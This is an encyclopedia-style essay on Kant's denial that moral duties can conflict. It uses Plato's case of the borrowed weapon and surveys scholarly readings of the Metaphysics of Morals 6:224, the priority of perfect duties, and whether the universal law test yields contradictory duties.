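# Conflicting maxims and contradictory duties

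## What would two contradictory categorical imperatives be?

Moral philosophers speak of a conflict of duties when a person seems bound to do each of two things but cannot do both. One of the oldest examples comes from Plato's *Republic*, where Cephalus suggests that justice is telling the truth and giving back what one has received. Socrates responds with the case of a man who receives weapons from a friend of sound mind, who later goes mad and demands them back. Socrates thinks everyone would admit that the man ought not to return them, and Cephalus agrees.

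Socrates used the case only to refute a definition, but it is still discussed because each course of action has a respectable principle behind it. Returning the weapon fits the maxim of giving back what one has borrowed, while withholding it fits the maxim of keeping people from harm. The owner's madness does not simply cancel the debt. A few lines later, Socrates gets Cephalus's heir, Polemarchus, to concede that the deposit is still "due to him in a sense".

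Most people find the case easy, but it is harder for anyone who believes, as Immanuel Kant (1724–1804) did, that moral duties bind unconditionally. If the borrower has an unconditional duty to give the weapon back and another to keep people from harm, he apparently breaks one of them whatever he does.

### Maxims and the universal law test

A maxim is the principle a person acts on. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kant's Moral Philosophy*, a full statement of a maxim includes an act, the circumstances and an end. The borrower might act on the maxim "When the owner of something I have borrowed asks for it, I will return it, so that he has what is his." Or he might act on the maxim "When handing something over would put people in danger, I will keep it, so that nobody gets hurt."

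A maxim belongs to whoever holds it, whereas a law is valid for every rational being. Kant's *Groundwork for the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785) connects the two with the universal law test, which it treats as the supreme principle of morality. The test is that one should act only on a maxim that one can at the same time will as a law for everyone. Later interpreters, including Onora O'Neill and John Rawls, read this as a procedure with four steps. One first states the maxim, then recasts it as a law of nature, so that everybody in those circumstances acts that way. One then asks whether the maxim is conceivable in such a world and, if so, whether one could rationally will to act on it there. A maxim that passes is universalisable, and one may act on it.

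Kant's false promise fails at the third step. A man needs money and knows that nobody will lend to him unless he promises to repay by a fixed date. His maxim is to borrow and promise repayment whenever he thinks himself in need, although he knows he will never repay. If everyone in need did this, nobody would believe such promises, and people would laugh at them as pretences. Both the promise and the loan it was meant to get would become impossible. Commentators call this a contradiction in conception, because one cannot even think of the maxim as a universal law.

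Kant also considers a man who is doing well and could easily help others who are struggling. The man takes nothing from them and does not envy them, but he will not contribute to their welfare. Kant grants that the human race could subsist if everyone acted this way. He even thinks it would do better than in a world where people chatter about sympathy and cheat each other when they can. Yet the man cannot will this as a universal law. Doing so would involve a contradiction in the will, because he may one day need help himself, and his own law would have robbed him of any hope of it.

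Kant matches the two kinds of failure to two kinds of duty. A contradiction in conception shows a perfect duty, which requires or forbids a definite kind of act and leaves no latitude. One must never make the lying promise, however convenient. A contradiction in the will shows an imperfect duty, which requires adopting an end, such as the happiness of others, but leaves latitude about how and how far to pursue it. One must help sometimes and to some extent. Kant warns in a footnote that he is saving his real division of duties for a later book, where the scheme is much more intricate.

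This rough sorting raises a problem for the rule that a perfect duty always overrides an imperfect one. Returning a borrowed thing looks like a perfect duty, since it concerns a definite object and a definite person. Keeping people from harm looks imperfect, at least where it means coming to their aid. Yet nearly everyone thinks the borrower should not return a weapon to an owner who has gone mad. A defender of the rule can reply that returning the weapon is itself a way of doing harm, so there are perfect duties on both sides, but then the rule cannot decide between them.

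### What kind of contradiction?

Kant never made it quite clear what contradicts what when a maxim fails, and his interpreters have read him in several ways.

On the logical reading, the universalised maxim describes an impossible world, in which everyone in need makes lying promises to repay, yet such promises no longer exist because nobody accepts them. *The Contradictions* (McCarty 2017) gives a cleaner example. If everyone acted on a maxim of owning slaves, every slave would own slaves.

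*Kant's Formula of Universal Law* (Korsgaard 1985) defends the practical reading, on which a maxim fails if universalizing it would defeat the agent's own purpose. The false promiser wants ready cash, and his lie works only because other people are mostly honest. If everyone used his method, it would stop producing cash.

Kleingeld (2017), in *Contradiction and Kant's Formula of Universal Law*, proposes a volitional reading that relies on the words "at the same time" in Kant's formula. The contradiction is between willing the maxim as one's own and willing it as a law for everyone. The false promiser, for example, would will both that he gets money by a lying promise and that nobody does. Kleingeld (2023), in *A Defense and Development of the Volitional Self-Contradiction Interpretation*, adds a second version, in which willing the maxim as a law conflicts with willing the means to one's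 own present and future ends.

The choice between the logical and practical readings hardly matters for promises and deposits, but it matters for violence, because killing does not depend on a social practice that overuse could destroy. Korsgaard imagines a maxim of killing babies who cry at night more than average, in order to get enough sleep. Everyone could act on it and killing would still be possible, so there is no contradiction on the logical reading. The practical reading works better for someone who murders a rival for a job, because he wants to keep the job and would be the next victim under his own law. But Korsgaard concedes that killing out of revenge or hatred is difficult for the practical reading too. McCarty regards the problem as fatal to both readings. He allows that universal killing for convenience produces a contradiction in the will, but argues that this would give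 only an imperfect duty not to kill, which is far too weak.

The dispute matters for the borrowed weapon because the harm the borrower fears is violence. An interpretation that cannot correctly explain what is wrong with violence will also make it hard to explain why he has a strict duty to withhold the weapon. It would have to rely on the looser duty to help others, and the conflict would look more lopsided than it is.

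### One imperative and many duties

Kant writes of the categorical imperative that there is "only a single one", the demand that one act on universalisable maxims, and that all imperatives of duty can be derived from it. A few pages later, however, he holds that duty can be expressed only in "categorical imperatives". The plural covers the commands of particular duties, such as the command not to make a deceiving promise, so long as it is more than advice about protecting one's credit. Two contradictory categorical imperatives would have to be commands of this kind, since there is only one supreme principle.

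A clash between categorical imperatives is serious because they apply whatever a person's aims are. Kant contrasts them with hypothetical imperatives, which tell a person what to do given some aim. He observes that we can always escape a hypothetical imperative by giving up the aim, so a woman who wants both to sleep late and to catch the early train can resolve the conflict by giving up either one. A borrower, by contrast, still has a duty to repay his debt even if he stops caring about debts.

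A conflict of duties is also a more serious problem for Kant than for a moralist with a plain list of rules. The moralist can amend the list when two rules conflict, but Kant's duties follow from a single principle, so a conflict between them casts doubt on the principle itself. Kant therefore had reason to deny, as he did, that duties could conflict at all.

### Four things people call a contradiction

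People use "contradictory" for several different situations in this area, and some notation helps distinguish them. Let A be the act of returning the weapon when the owner demands it, let OA mean that the borrower ought to do A, and let ¬ mean "not".

**A maxim that cannot be a universal law.** Only one maxim is involved, and the contradiction appears when somebody tries to will it as a law, with the false promise as the standard case. Kant describes the wrongdoing itself as inclination resisting reason rather than as a contradiction, because he thinks that a person who breaks a duty wants the law to hold for everyone else and makes an exception for themselves.

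Neither of the borrower's maxims fails in this way. If everyone returned what they had borrowed, lending would flourish. The British philosopher F. H. Bradley objected that "Succour the poor" presupposes the poverty it would abolish, so by Kant's standard it ought to count as immoral. One could say the same about preventing harm. Korsgaard convincingly answers that the helper's purpose was to relieve the poor, and a world without poverty satisfies that purpose. So both maxims pass, but the borrower still can't act on both when the mad friend is at the door. Passing shows only that one may act on a maxim, and a duty arises when the maxim of doing otherwise fails.

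**OA and ¬OA.** The borrower ought to return the weapon, and it is not the case that he ought to. This is a plain contradiction, so one of the two statements must be false. Two people who disagree about the case might each hold one of them, but nobody can consistently hold both.

**OA and O¬A.** The borrower ought to return the weapon, and he ought not to return it. In ordinary English this sounds like the previous pair, but the "not" now applies to the act instead of the duty. ¬OA means that he has no duty to return the weapon and is free to return it if he likes, whereas O¬A means that he has a duty not to return it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Dilemmas* points out that the contradictory of OA is ¬OA, so OA and O¬A do not contradict each other without an extra premise about duty. One such premise, which many people find obvious, is that nobody can have a duty to do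 what he has a duty not to do.

**OA and OB, where one cannot do both.** Let B be the act of keeping the owner and those around him from harm. A and B are incompatible only because the owner has gone mad. On an ordinary day, the borrower can return the weapon and everybody is safe. The philosopher Ruth Barcan Marcus calls a set of rules consistent if there is some possible world in which people can obey all of them in all circumstances. The borrower's two rules are consistent in this sense, since we can imagine a world in which no lender ever goes mad. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on dilemmas remarks that this kind of consistency is no comfort to a person who faces the conflict in this world.

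Two contradictory categorical imperatives would be a case of this last situation, in which circumstances prevent a person from fulfilling two unconditional duties together. In the borrower's decision, the conflict begins to look like OA and O¬A. If he can keep people safe only by holding on to the weapon, then doing B means not doing A, and his duty to do B looks like a duty not to do A. The question is whether both duties really bind him at that moment, or whether one of them only seems to.

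Most people would say that only one of the two duties determines what the borrower of the weapon should do. Philosophers reserve the term genuine dilemma for a situation in which a person ought to do each of two acts, can do either but not both, and neither duty overrides the other. Many think the borrower's situation is too easy to qualify, since protecting people from serious harm matters more than prompt repayment, and he can return the weapon later, when his friend is no longer dangerous. But agreement about what he should do doesn't settle what happened to his duty to return the weapon. A stronger duty may have outweighed it, or it may never have applied to owners who have lost their minds. Socrates' concession that the weapon is still due "in a sense" fits the first account better, though it doesn't prove it.

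Kant, the British philosopher W. D. Ross and John Stuart Mill belonged to opposed schools, but all three assumed that an adequate moral theory would leave no genuine dilemmas, in which a person faces two conflicting duties and neither overrides the other. Kant and Ross were deontologists, who, on one common definition reported in Rawling's *Deontology*, set out moral duty as a system of rules. Mill was a consequentialist, who judged the morality of actions by the impersonal value of their consequences. Philosophers have begun to challenge the assumption that there are no genuine dilemmas only in the last sixty years or so.

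## What did Kant say about colliding duties?

Kant's denial that duties collide takes up a single paragraph in the introduction to the *Metaphysics of Morals* (1797), the late book in which he worked out the division of duties he had postponed in the *Groundwork*. Scholars cite the paragraph as 6:224, its volume and page in the standard German edition. Timmermann (2013), in *Kantian Dilemmas?*, finds no other explicit discussion of moral conflict in Kant's published works, so interpreters have had to supplement these few sentences with lecture notes and remarks elsewhere.

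### The paragraph at 6:224

In *General Introduction to the Metaphysic of Morals*, as an older translation titles these pages, Kant defines obligation as the necessity of a free action under a categorical imperative. A duty is any action to which an obligation binds someone. This necessity is practical rather than physical. The borrower may well fail to return the weapon, but if returning it is his duty, he has no rationally acceptable alternative. Kant therefore calls what duty requires morally necessary and what it forbids morally impossible.

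He then defines a collision as a relation between two duties in which one would cancel the other, wholly or in part. The borrower's duty to keep people from harm might cancel his duty to return a sword, or reduce it to a duty to return the scabbard. Kant thinks that neither can happen to a real duty, and that a collision of duties is therefore inconceivable. Two opposed rules cannot both be necessary at the same time, so if it is a duty to follow one of them, following the other is not a duty and is even contrary to duty.

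Kant does allow conflicts between grounds of obligation, which are considerations that count in favor of a duty but may be too weak to establish one. A person may have two such grounds in a rule he prescribes to himself, and an insufficient ground creates no duty. Translators differ over how many of the two are insufficient. In W. Hastie's older translation, perhaps neither ground is sufficient. In Mary Gregor's, now the usual one, "one or the other" is not sufficient. Gregor's wording fits better with Kant's next remark, that one of the two is not a duty, which suggests that the other is.

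Salam (2014), in *Perfect and Imperfect Rights, Duties and Obligations*, finds an ambiguity even in Gregor's version. Kant may mean that one ground suffices on its own and the other doesn't, or that neither does until we have considered the other. On the second reading, the borrower cannot tell whether he has a duty to return the weapon until he has considered everything else that bears on the case.

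Kant ends the paragraph by clarifying that when two grounds conflict, the stronger ground of obligation wins, not the stronger obligation. This means the borrower only ever had one obligation, and he keeps it. If the stronger obligation won instead, he would have two and break the weaker one. Similarly, a court that hears two claims to the same house finds that one claimant owns it and that the other, despite some evidence in their favour, does not. It doesn't find that both own the house and one has the stronger right to it.

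### Does the argument prove its conclusion?

Kant is right that if the borrower has a duty to return the weapon, withholding it is contrary to duty. But this doesn't rule out genuine dilemmas. Someone who believes in them can agree, and add that returning the weapon is also contrary to duty, so the borrower violates a duty either way. Kant's argument therefore depends on the claim that two opposed rules cannot both be necessary.

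Kant's own definitions reveal an assumption behind that claim. OA again means that the borrower ought to return the weapon, and O¬A that he ought not to. If OA holds, returning it is morally necessary, so withholding it is morally impossible, meaning not allowed. If O¬A holds, withholding it is morally necessary. These two results contradict each other only if whatever is morally necessary is also morally possible, because withholding would then be both allowed and not allowed.

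For other kinds of necessity the extra premise is safe, since whatever must happen can happen. For duty it amounts to the principle that nobody can have a duty to do something forbidden, which a believer in dilemmas denies. Kant defines an allowed action as one that is not contrary to obligation, but this definition doesn't support the premise. In a genuine dilemma each of the two acts is contrary to an obligation, so neither is allowed. This result is grim, but the definition alone doesn't make it absurd.

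Vigilantius, who attended Kant's lectures in the 1790s, recorded a slightly fuller version of the argument in his notes. It says that a law can be universal, and so necessary, only if its opposite is impossible, so two universal duties cannot contradict each other. This version rests on the concept of law rather than the concept of duty. It is quite persuasive for directly opposed commands, because a single lawgiver who told everyone both to do something and not to do it would not have given a law.

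The borrower's rules are not opposed in that way, since they conflict only because the owner has gone mad. Salam points out that circumstances can make even two prohibitions conflict. "Don't eat" and "don't starve" conflict wherever medicine cannot keep alive a person who doesn't eat. The passage at 6:224 can apply to such rules only if Kant means by "rule" what the rule requires of a particular person in a particular situation. He probably does, because he defines duty in terms of particular actions.

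So the conclusion follows mostly from the definition. Salam regards this as a merit. In his view, Kant noticed a fact about the logic of moral language, that "oughts" cannot conflict, and kept it apart from the obvious fact that moral considerations do. This is a fair reading of Kant, but it gives people who use "duty" for claims that can still hold when outweighed no reason to change their minds. The definition also implies that a borrower who rightly keeps the weapon has broken no duty to its owner, because the losing ground was never a duty. Some people will find that obvious and others will think it leaves something out, and a definition can't settle which of them is right.

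### What earlier writers had allowed

Kant was correcting a tradition of natural law philosophers, starting with the Dutch jurist Hugo Grotius, who pictured morality as a body of rules resembling the law of a state. Anyone who holds such a view needs a way to handle conflicts between the rules. According to Salam, several of these philosophers used the distinction between perfect and imperfect duties for this purpose. *Perfect and Imperfect Duty* (2022) explains that, unlike Kant, they defined perfect duties as those essential to human society and imperfect duties as those merely beneficial to it. On that scheme it makes sense to put perfect duties first, because a society has to exist before anyone can improve it. Kant replaced the scheme with his two kinds of contradiction, and it is much less clear that perfect duties should still come first under his version.

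Di Giulio (2023), in *Ein Konflikt in der Maxime*, compares Kant with three models of moral conflict that were influential in his time. Two come from the German philosophers Christian Wolff and Alexander Baumgarten, and the third from the Jesuit casuists. Kant knew Baumgarten's work closely and annotated his own copy of Baumgarten's textbook of practical philosophy. In the Vigilantius lectures, he discusses a Latin saying that the stronger moral cause wins in a collision, and explains that it means only that an insufficient ground yields no obligation. He makes the same correction in the last sentence of 6:224, so he seems to have kept the school's vocabulary of strength but changed what the strength belongs to.

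Casuistry, the study of difficult cases of conscience, had a worse reputation. In *Kant's Casuistical Questions*, Ramsauer (2026) writes that it flourished after the Council of Trent (1545–1563) decreed that sinners must confess any circumstance that might alter the nature of a sin. One collection, by Antonio Diana, ran to nine volumes and more than 28,000 cases. The doctrine of probabilism developed alongside it. In 1577 Bartolomé de Medina argued that in a difficult case a person may follow the opinion less likely to be correct, provided that a serious authority has defended it with good arguments. Medina had in mind a confessor judging a penitent who had acted in good faith. Critics such as Pascal thought the doctrine had become a way to excuse anything.

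Kant shared their contempt, and in his lectures he described probabilist casuistry as cheating conscience by sophistry. His account of grounds also rules it out. A borrower with two respectable opinions may not choose the more convenient one, because at most one of the grounds makes a duty and he has to find out which.

Di Giulio's German title means "a conflict in the maxim", which matches an easily overlooked detail of 6:224, where Kant places the two grounds in a rule that a person prescribes to himself. The conflict is therefore within the person's own principle of action, not between moral laws. On Di Giulio's account, resolving it depends partly on a consistent moral theory and partly on how conscientiously the person judges.

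### Limiting one maxim by another

In the second half of the *Metaphysics of Morals*, available in English as *The Metaphysical Elements of Ethics*, Kant contrasts the strict obligation of duties of right with the indeterminate obligation of ethical duties. Duties of right are those that a state could enforce. *The Metaphysics of Morals* gives the example of a creditor, who may not only appeal to a debtor's conscience but also have him compelled to pay. Ethical duties require a person to adopt ends, and no law can make anyone do that. One such duty is to develop one's abilities, and no principle of reason fixes how far one must go.

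At 6:390 Kant qualifies this latitude by saying that it only permits us to limit one maxim of duty by another, as love of one's parents may limit love of one's neighbour. It does not permit exceptions to a maxim of duty. Suppose someone spends his one free evening with his sick father instead of helping at the poorhouse. He has not suspended the duty to help others, because he still holds the maxim of helping them and has only limited it by the maxim of loving his parents.

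How often such limits come into play depends on how much latitude the duty to help allows, which is disputed. On a rigorist reading, a person may decline to help only if another moral demand takes precedence, not merely because they have done enough for now. *Perfect and Imperfect Duty* assumes this view, whereas *Kant on Imperfect Duties* (2025) defends the rival, latitudinal reading but grants that Kant's texts lend some support to each. Grounds of obligation compete almost every time a person spends time or money if the rigorists are right, but many of these conflicts disappear on the latitudinal reading, because the person was free to do something else anyway.

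The passage helps the borrower less than one might hope, because Kant allows other duties to limit how far we go in helping people, but nothing at 6:390 allows the maxim of helping people to limit what we owe.

### The questions Kant left hanging

Kant also attached eight sets of "casuistical questions" to his discussions of particular ethical duties, and several seem to describe colliding duties. He asks whether it is murder to throw oneself to certain death to save one's country, as the legendary Roman Curtius did. He also describes a man who has been bitten by a mad dog, feels the disease coming on, and kills himself so that he will not harm others in his madness. Kant asks whether the man did wrong but doesn't answer. In his system, the duty not to kill oneself is perfect and the duty to promote the good of others is imperfect, so these questions would seem to be already settled if perfect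 duties always took priority.

Commentators disagree about the purpose of Kant's casuistical questions. Some, including Onora O'Neill, take them to be open conflicts between grounds. Schuessler (2021), in *Kant casuistry and casuistical questions*, connects them with the Pietist practices of Kant's upbringing and treats them as classroom exercises. Ramsauer objects that senior Kant scholars keep failing this supposed test of basic knowledge, and proposes that the questions are meant to make readers aware of the difficulties of moral life, including how easily we argue ourselves out of our duties.

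Ramsauer's survey makes the questions weaker evidence that Kant was flexible. By his count, only the two cases just described involve conflicting grounds, and in his lectures Kant decided against the suicide in both. In his private notes, Kant treated the question about smallpox inoculation, which then meant infection with live virus, as a clash between morality and mere prudence rather than a third case of conflicting grounds, and he decided against inoculation.

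Ramsauer also excludes Kant's question about Frederick the Great, who supposedly carried poison into battle so that, if captured, he could not be forced to accept a ransom harmful to Prussia. A king can both stay alive and refuse the ransom, so the two duties conflict only if he is too frail to hold out. But this case is hard to separate from the borrower's, because the borrower's duties also conflict only because of an unlucky fact about a human mind.

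When Kant discusses sex within marriage, he asks whether there might be a permissive law of reason which, when its determining grounds collide, allows something otherwise forbidden in order to prevent a greater violation. Ramsauer doesn't see an obvious conflict of grounds here, but Kant himself uses the word "collision". A yes would have helped the borrower's case, but Kant doesn't give one.

### Do perfect duties always win?

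Salam thinks that Kant, whatever vocabulary he used, held that a perfect duty always overrides an imperfect one. In the lecture notes, imperfect duties "always succumb to perfect ones", and Kant wrote in his copy of Baumgarten that the perfect duty prevails wherever the two conflict.

Two examples from the lectures show that Kant's talk of grounds did not make the rule less strict. In one, a friend who was once kind to me falls into distress, but I have set my money aside to pay a debt to a rich creditor who would hardly notice a delay. Kant still thinks the choice is easy, because the debt, unlike gratitude, binds absolutely. In the other, a witness must give testimony that will hurt his father or a benefactor. Kant maintains that loyalty and gratitude are mere grounds, while truthfulness obligates the witness.

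Kant is less explicit in his published works. A passage in the *Critique of Practical Reason* (1788) distinguishes laws that supply only a ground of obligation from laws that actually obligate, and illustrates the difference by contrasting what people need with what they have a right to. Kant calls duties based on rights essential and duties based on needs nonessential. His notorious refusal to permit a lie even to a murderer at the door supports the same reading, as does his remark that a court should reject with contempt a proposal to spare a condemned man who agrees to dangerous medical experiments, however useful the results.

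This is strong evidence of what Kant believed, though much of it comes from a listener's notes and a private jotting. It is weaker evidence that he was justified in believing it. Salam counts twelve ways in which Kant distinguishes perfect from imperfect duties and finds that none of them supports the rule.

The latitude of imperfect duties doesn't show that perfect duties override them, though it is the most tempting reason to think so. Suppose that any of three acts would fulfil an imperfect duty, that only one act would fulfil a perfect duty, and that the perfect duty rules out just one of the three. One should then do what the perfect duty requires and fulfil the imperfect duty in one of the two remaining ways. Neither duty overrides the other here, since the person can satisfy both. If the perfect duty instead rules out all three acts, the mere fact that the imperfect duty could otherwise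 have been fulfilled in several ways is no reason to abandon it.

Salam also considers a 2004 argument by Timmermann. Nobody can will a maxim as a universal law if nobody can conceive it as one, so violations of perfect duty fail the universal law test twice, while violations of imperfect duty fail only once. Salam replies that a man shot twice through the heart is no more dead than a man shot once. The reply seems right, because the test only separates permissible maxims from impermissible ones, and a second failure doesn't make a maxim any less permissible. He adds a case that ought to trouble anyone who likes Kant's rule. Someone can either repay a penny to a rich lender or give a million pounds to the poor, but not both, and the rule requires them to repay the penny.

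If only the duty to return the weapon counts as perfect, the rule has an ugly result. The borrower should look for other ways to protect people, perhaps by warning the neighbours, but he must return the weapon even if he finds none. Kant holds that people are not responsible for the bad consequences of an action they were obliged to perform, though they may be responsible for those of a wrongful action. He would therefore not hold the borrower responsible for harm that followed from returning the weapon, but might do so for the consequences of wrongly keeping it.

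### White against Salmieri

Mark D. White, who defends Kant as a friend of political liberty, rejects the rule that perfect duties automatically come first. In *Despite Complications and Inconsistencies, the Core of Kantian Ethics Is Classically Liberal* (2016), part of an online debate in Cato Unbound, he argues that the duty with the stronger ground should prevail. By "ground" he means the substance behind a duty. An imperfect duty to help may have an innocent life as its ground, and White thinks this can outweigh the ground of a perfect duty such as truthfulness. He thinks Kant concluded otherwise because his enthusiasm for honesty led him to misapply his own principles.

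Gregory Salmieri asked for the texts behind this reading, and White pointed him to 6:224. In Cato Unbound's *Kant vs. White on Conflicts of Duty*, Salmieri replies that the paragraph counts against White's reading. He takes it to mean that if two rules conflict, at least one was never a duty, only a rule that somebody had adopted.

Salmieri illustrates this with a story from his teens, when he had resolved to take every chance to play blues guitar in public. One night, as he was about to go on stage at a bar, the manager asked whether he was over 21. Kant recognises a duty to develop one's talents, but not a duty to do so at every opportunity, so the resolution had no authority against the duty not to lie. On this view, imperfect duties apply only to choices that perfect duties leave open. Salmieri also denies that an innocent life could be a ground of obligation for Kant, because every duty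 has the same ground, which is that one cannot will the contrary maxim as a universal law.

The text partly supports both White and Salmieri. Kant doesn't mention perfect or imperfect duties at 6:224, and a comparison of strengths is at least compatible with White's weighing. But White has to explain away the lectures, where Kant considers a kindness owed to a friend in distress and decides in favor of the rich creditor. The lectures are also a problem for Salmieri, because Kant lists loyalty to a father among the insufficient grounds, and such loyalty is hardly a private resolution like playing at every jam session. And if every duty has an identical ground, it is hard to see what Kant could have meant by calling one ground stronger than another.

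Under White's weighing, the borrower may keep the weapon, as most people think he should. On Salmieri's reading, he would have to ask which of his two rules is only a resolution. This is most likely the rule of protecting people by keeping other people's property, since that is only one of many ways to carry out the duty to help. He could stall or refuse to come to the door, but if he really has a duty to honor the owner's claim, he couldn't refuse it for good.

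### Timmermann on right and regret

Timmermann agrees with Salmieri that Kant leaves no room for genuine dilemmas, but he thinks much more highly of the ground that loses. In his account, a ground of obligation results from a valid argument that the person correctly judges to apply to the situation. Even when such a ground is defeated, it isn't an illusion or a private whim. He also holds that grounds conflict only within ethical duty.

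This makes room for moral residue, meaning whatever remains owed or regretted after a conflict is settled. Someone who has time to visit only one of two friends in hospital does nothing wrong by visiting one, since the ground for visiting the other produced no duty. But that ground was real, so she has reason to regret missing the other visit and to go the next day if she can. Her regret differs from guilt, which would imply that she had broken a duty. Timmermann adds that the principle that "ought implies can" still holds. At most one of the competing grounds becomes a duty, so nobody is obliged to do the impossible.

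The restriction to ethical duty complicates the borrower's case. Kant classes keeping a contractual promise as a duty of right, and returning a deposit on demand looks like the same kind of duty. If so, whether the owner has a right to the weapon at this moment is a question for the theory of right, and his claim isn't a ground to be weighed against the good of the neighbours.

Kant's theory of right suggests an answer. He argues that using force against someone is right when it prevents that person from hindering the freedom of others. If the owner wants the weapon in order to attack somebody, withholding it prevents such a hindrance, and he has no right to have it now. The borrower's duty to help others therefore doesn't have to outweigh a duty to return it. The owner regains his right when he recovers, which also makes sense of Socrates' concession that the deposit is still due "in a sense".

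The solution is less secure if the owner is merely mad and has threatened nobody. Elsewhere, Kant forbids us to benefit people according to our own idea of their happiness, except young children and the insane. That exception might justify keeping a weapon from a madman for his own good, but Kant is discussing gifts there rather than debts.

### What makes a ground strong?

Kant never gave an account of strength, so none of these readings can draw on one. Di Napoli and Nunes (2009), in *A questão do conflito de deveres no sistema ético kantiano*, complain that the argument of 6:224 is vague and depends almost entirely on the idea of a ground of obligation, which Kant does not clearly explain. Timmermann, who is more sympathetic, also concedes that it is hard to determine in theory what makes some grounds stronger than others.

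Di Napoli and Nunes find one further clue later in the *Metaphysics of Morals*, where Kant insists that each duty has only one ground and treats that ground as something like a proof. Anyone who offers two proofs of a duty either has no valid proof yet or has confused two duties. For example, someone who tries to prove the duty of truthfulness from the harm that lies do to others has actually proved a duty of benevolence. Several weak reasons together cannot make up for one another's defects.

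This fits badly with the picture of a scale. If grounds work like proofs, the borrower can't add up the danger to his neighbours, the danger to the owner and the alarm in the street until together they outweigh the deposit, since three bad proofs don't make a good one. A "stronger" ground would then be a sufficient one. That would explain why Kant felt no need for a way to measure strength, but it would also leave the formula at 6:224 with little practical use, because the borrower would have to know which act was his duty before he could tell which ground was stronger.

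## Can the universal law test produce contradictory duties?

If the borrower must know which act is his duty before he can tell which ground is stronger, he needs another way to identify his duty. Kant's answer ought to be the universal law test, since he thought one could derive every imperative of duty from it. But the test might yield two duties that conflict, and then Kant's own principle would refute his claim that duties never collide.

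### Two permissions

Kant's formula requires people to act only on universalisable maxims, but it doesn't require them to act on every universalisable maxim. In *The Problem with Using a Maxim Permissibility Test to Derive Obligations*, Samuel Kahn therefore concludes that a maxim is permissible if it passes the test and impermissible if it fails, but that neither result makes it obligatory.

The borrower's two maxims both pass, so he may return the weapon and he may also keep it. He can't do both, but the two permissions don't contradict each other. Similarly, someone who may eat either meat or fish has to choose, but has no conflict of duties. Kant makes fun of the person who cannot treat that choice as morally indifferent and "strews all his steps with duties, as with mantraps."

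If passing the universal law test made a maxim obligatory, as a few readers since Fichte have supposed, the test would immediately produce contradictory duties. In *Nary an Obligatory Maxim from Kant's Universalizability Tests* (2022), Kahn considers four maxims about using hand sanitiser after petting dogs: always to use it, sometimes to use it, never to use it, and sometimes not to use it. No sensible version of the test would reject any of them, so all four would be duties, and nobody could fulfil them together. Kahn also imagines 31 maxims of sometimes setting the thermostat to a particular temperature, one for each degree from 55 to 85. If they all passed, everyone would have a duty to use all 31 temperatures at some time.

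Patricia Kitcher has proposed a more careful rule, under which the result depends on the maxim's form. If "I will keep my promises" passes the test, then keeping promises is obligatory, whereas a maxim of the form "I will do this if I like" yields only a permission. Kahn replies that a person may decline to adopt a maxim that merely passes. The maxim of keeping promises therefore creates no duty for someone who permissibly declines it. Kitcher would first have to show that the maxim is obligatory, and passing the test doesn't show that.

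### What a failed maxim forbids

Suppose the borrower's maxim is "I keep what I borrowed when it suits me." If everyone acted on it, nobody would lend anything, and there would be no borrowed things to keep. The maxim fails the test, so he is not permitted to act on it.

Even though this maxim fails the test, the borrower may still be permitted to keep the weapon. Korsgaard describes the test as a check on whether the reasons contained in a maxim are sufficient for the action. The failure shows that the borrower's convenience is not a sufficient reason for keeping someone else's property, but the safety of his neighbours might be.

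In *A Kantian Solution to the Trolley Problem*, Kleingeld (2020) states two rules that connect maxims with acts. The first is that a permissible act remains permissible even when someone performs it on an impermissible maxim. Kant's example is a shopkeeper who charges children the right price only because honesty is good for business. Kleingeld adds a rescuer who revives an accident victim purely to practise for a test that will raise her salary. Her maxim is bad, but she still ought to revive the victim. The second rule is that an act is impermissible if people can perform it only on impermissible maxims.

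Under these rules, the test forbids an act only if every maxim that could lead someone to do it fails. A borrower who keeps the madman's sword because he has grown fond of it acts on a bad maxim and deserves criticism. But he does the same thing as a borrower who keeps it to prevent a killing, so his bad maxim alone doesn't show that the test forbids keeping the sword.

### From a forbidden maxim to a duty

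Kant also thought there should be duties to act, such as the duty to help others, and many of his followers think a moral principle that yielded only prohibitions would be incomplete. Kahn calls an obligation to adopt a particular maxim a positive duty, and an obligation not to adopt one a negative duty. This distinction is independent of the one between perfect and imperfect duties.

The Kant scholar Barbara Herman derives positive duties directly from negative ones. She argues that because the maxim of never helping anyone fails the test, we must adopt its contradictory, "to help some others sometimes". Paul Guyer explicitly compares maxims to statements. Just as the contradictory of a false statement is true, adopting the contradictory of an impermissible maxim is necessary.

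*Why positive duties cannot be derived from Kant's Formula of Universal Law* is Kahn's most detailed attack on this step. One of two contradictory statements must be true, but a person can lack both of two opposed maxims. The Egyptian pharaohs never ate meat from factory farms, yet they had no maxim of never eating it, because they lacked the concept. A maxim is a principle by which a person governs themselves, so a description of their behaviour can be accurate without being their maxim. A person can therefore comply with the ban on a maxim by having no maxim on the subject.

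The pharaohs are an exotic counterexample to a claim about helping other people, a subject on which nearly everyone has some view. Guus Duindam gives a more ordinary case in *Deriving Positive Duties from Kant's Formula of Universal Law* (2023). Someone may never have resolved either to neglect their talents or to develop them. Kant recognised the difference between lacking a resolution to comply and resolving not to. He thought that failing to live up to an imperfect duty shows a lack of moral worth, and that only making it one's principle not to comply is a vice. Herman's step overlooks people who have made neither resolution.

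### O'Neill's pairs of maxims

Onora O'Neill avoids this difficulty in *Acting on Principle*, first published in 1975, by considering only a person deliberating about what to do. Kahn sets out O'Neill's proposal in *On the Expressive Limits of Kant's Universalizability Tests*.

O'Neill turns a maxim into a statement about a world where it holds as a law of nature. "I will never help anyone" becomes "Nobody ever helps anyone." Two maxims are contrary if their corresponding statements cannot both be true. Both statements can be false, as they are in the actual world, where some people help and others don't. Someone deciding whether to help can adopt only one maxim of the pair. If only one is permissible, it is obligatory.

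Testing both maxims can have three outcomes:

| Result of testing a maxim and its contrary | The test by itself | O'Neill's verdict | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| One passes, the other fails | One permissible, the other forbidden | The one that passes is obligatory, the other forbidden | Helping others; never helping anyone |
| Both pass | Both permissible | Both merely permissible | Buying toy trains; never buying toy trains |
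| Both fail | Both forbidden | Both merely permissible | Buying toy trains but never selling them; selling toy trains but never buying them |

"Merely permissible" means permissible but not obligatory. The two verdicts differ most sharply when both maxims fail. If everyone bought toy trains and nobody sold any, there would be no trains to buy, and if everyone sold and nobody bought, there would be no customers. Both maxims therefore fail, yet collectors and shopkeepers do nothing wrong by acting on them. O'Neill concludes that when a maxim and its contrary both fail, a person may act on either. According to Kahn's *Positive Duties, Kant's Universalizability Tests, and Contradictions*, O'Neill admits that Kant would not have accepted this, because for him a maxim that fails is impermissible.

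### Four diets

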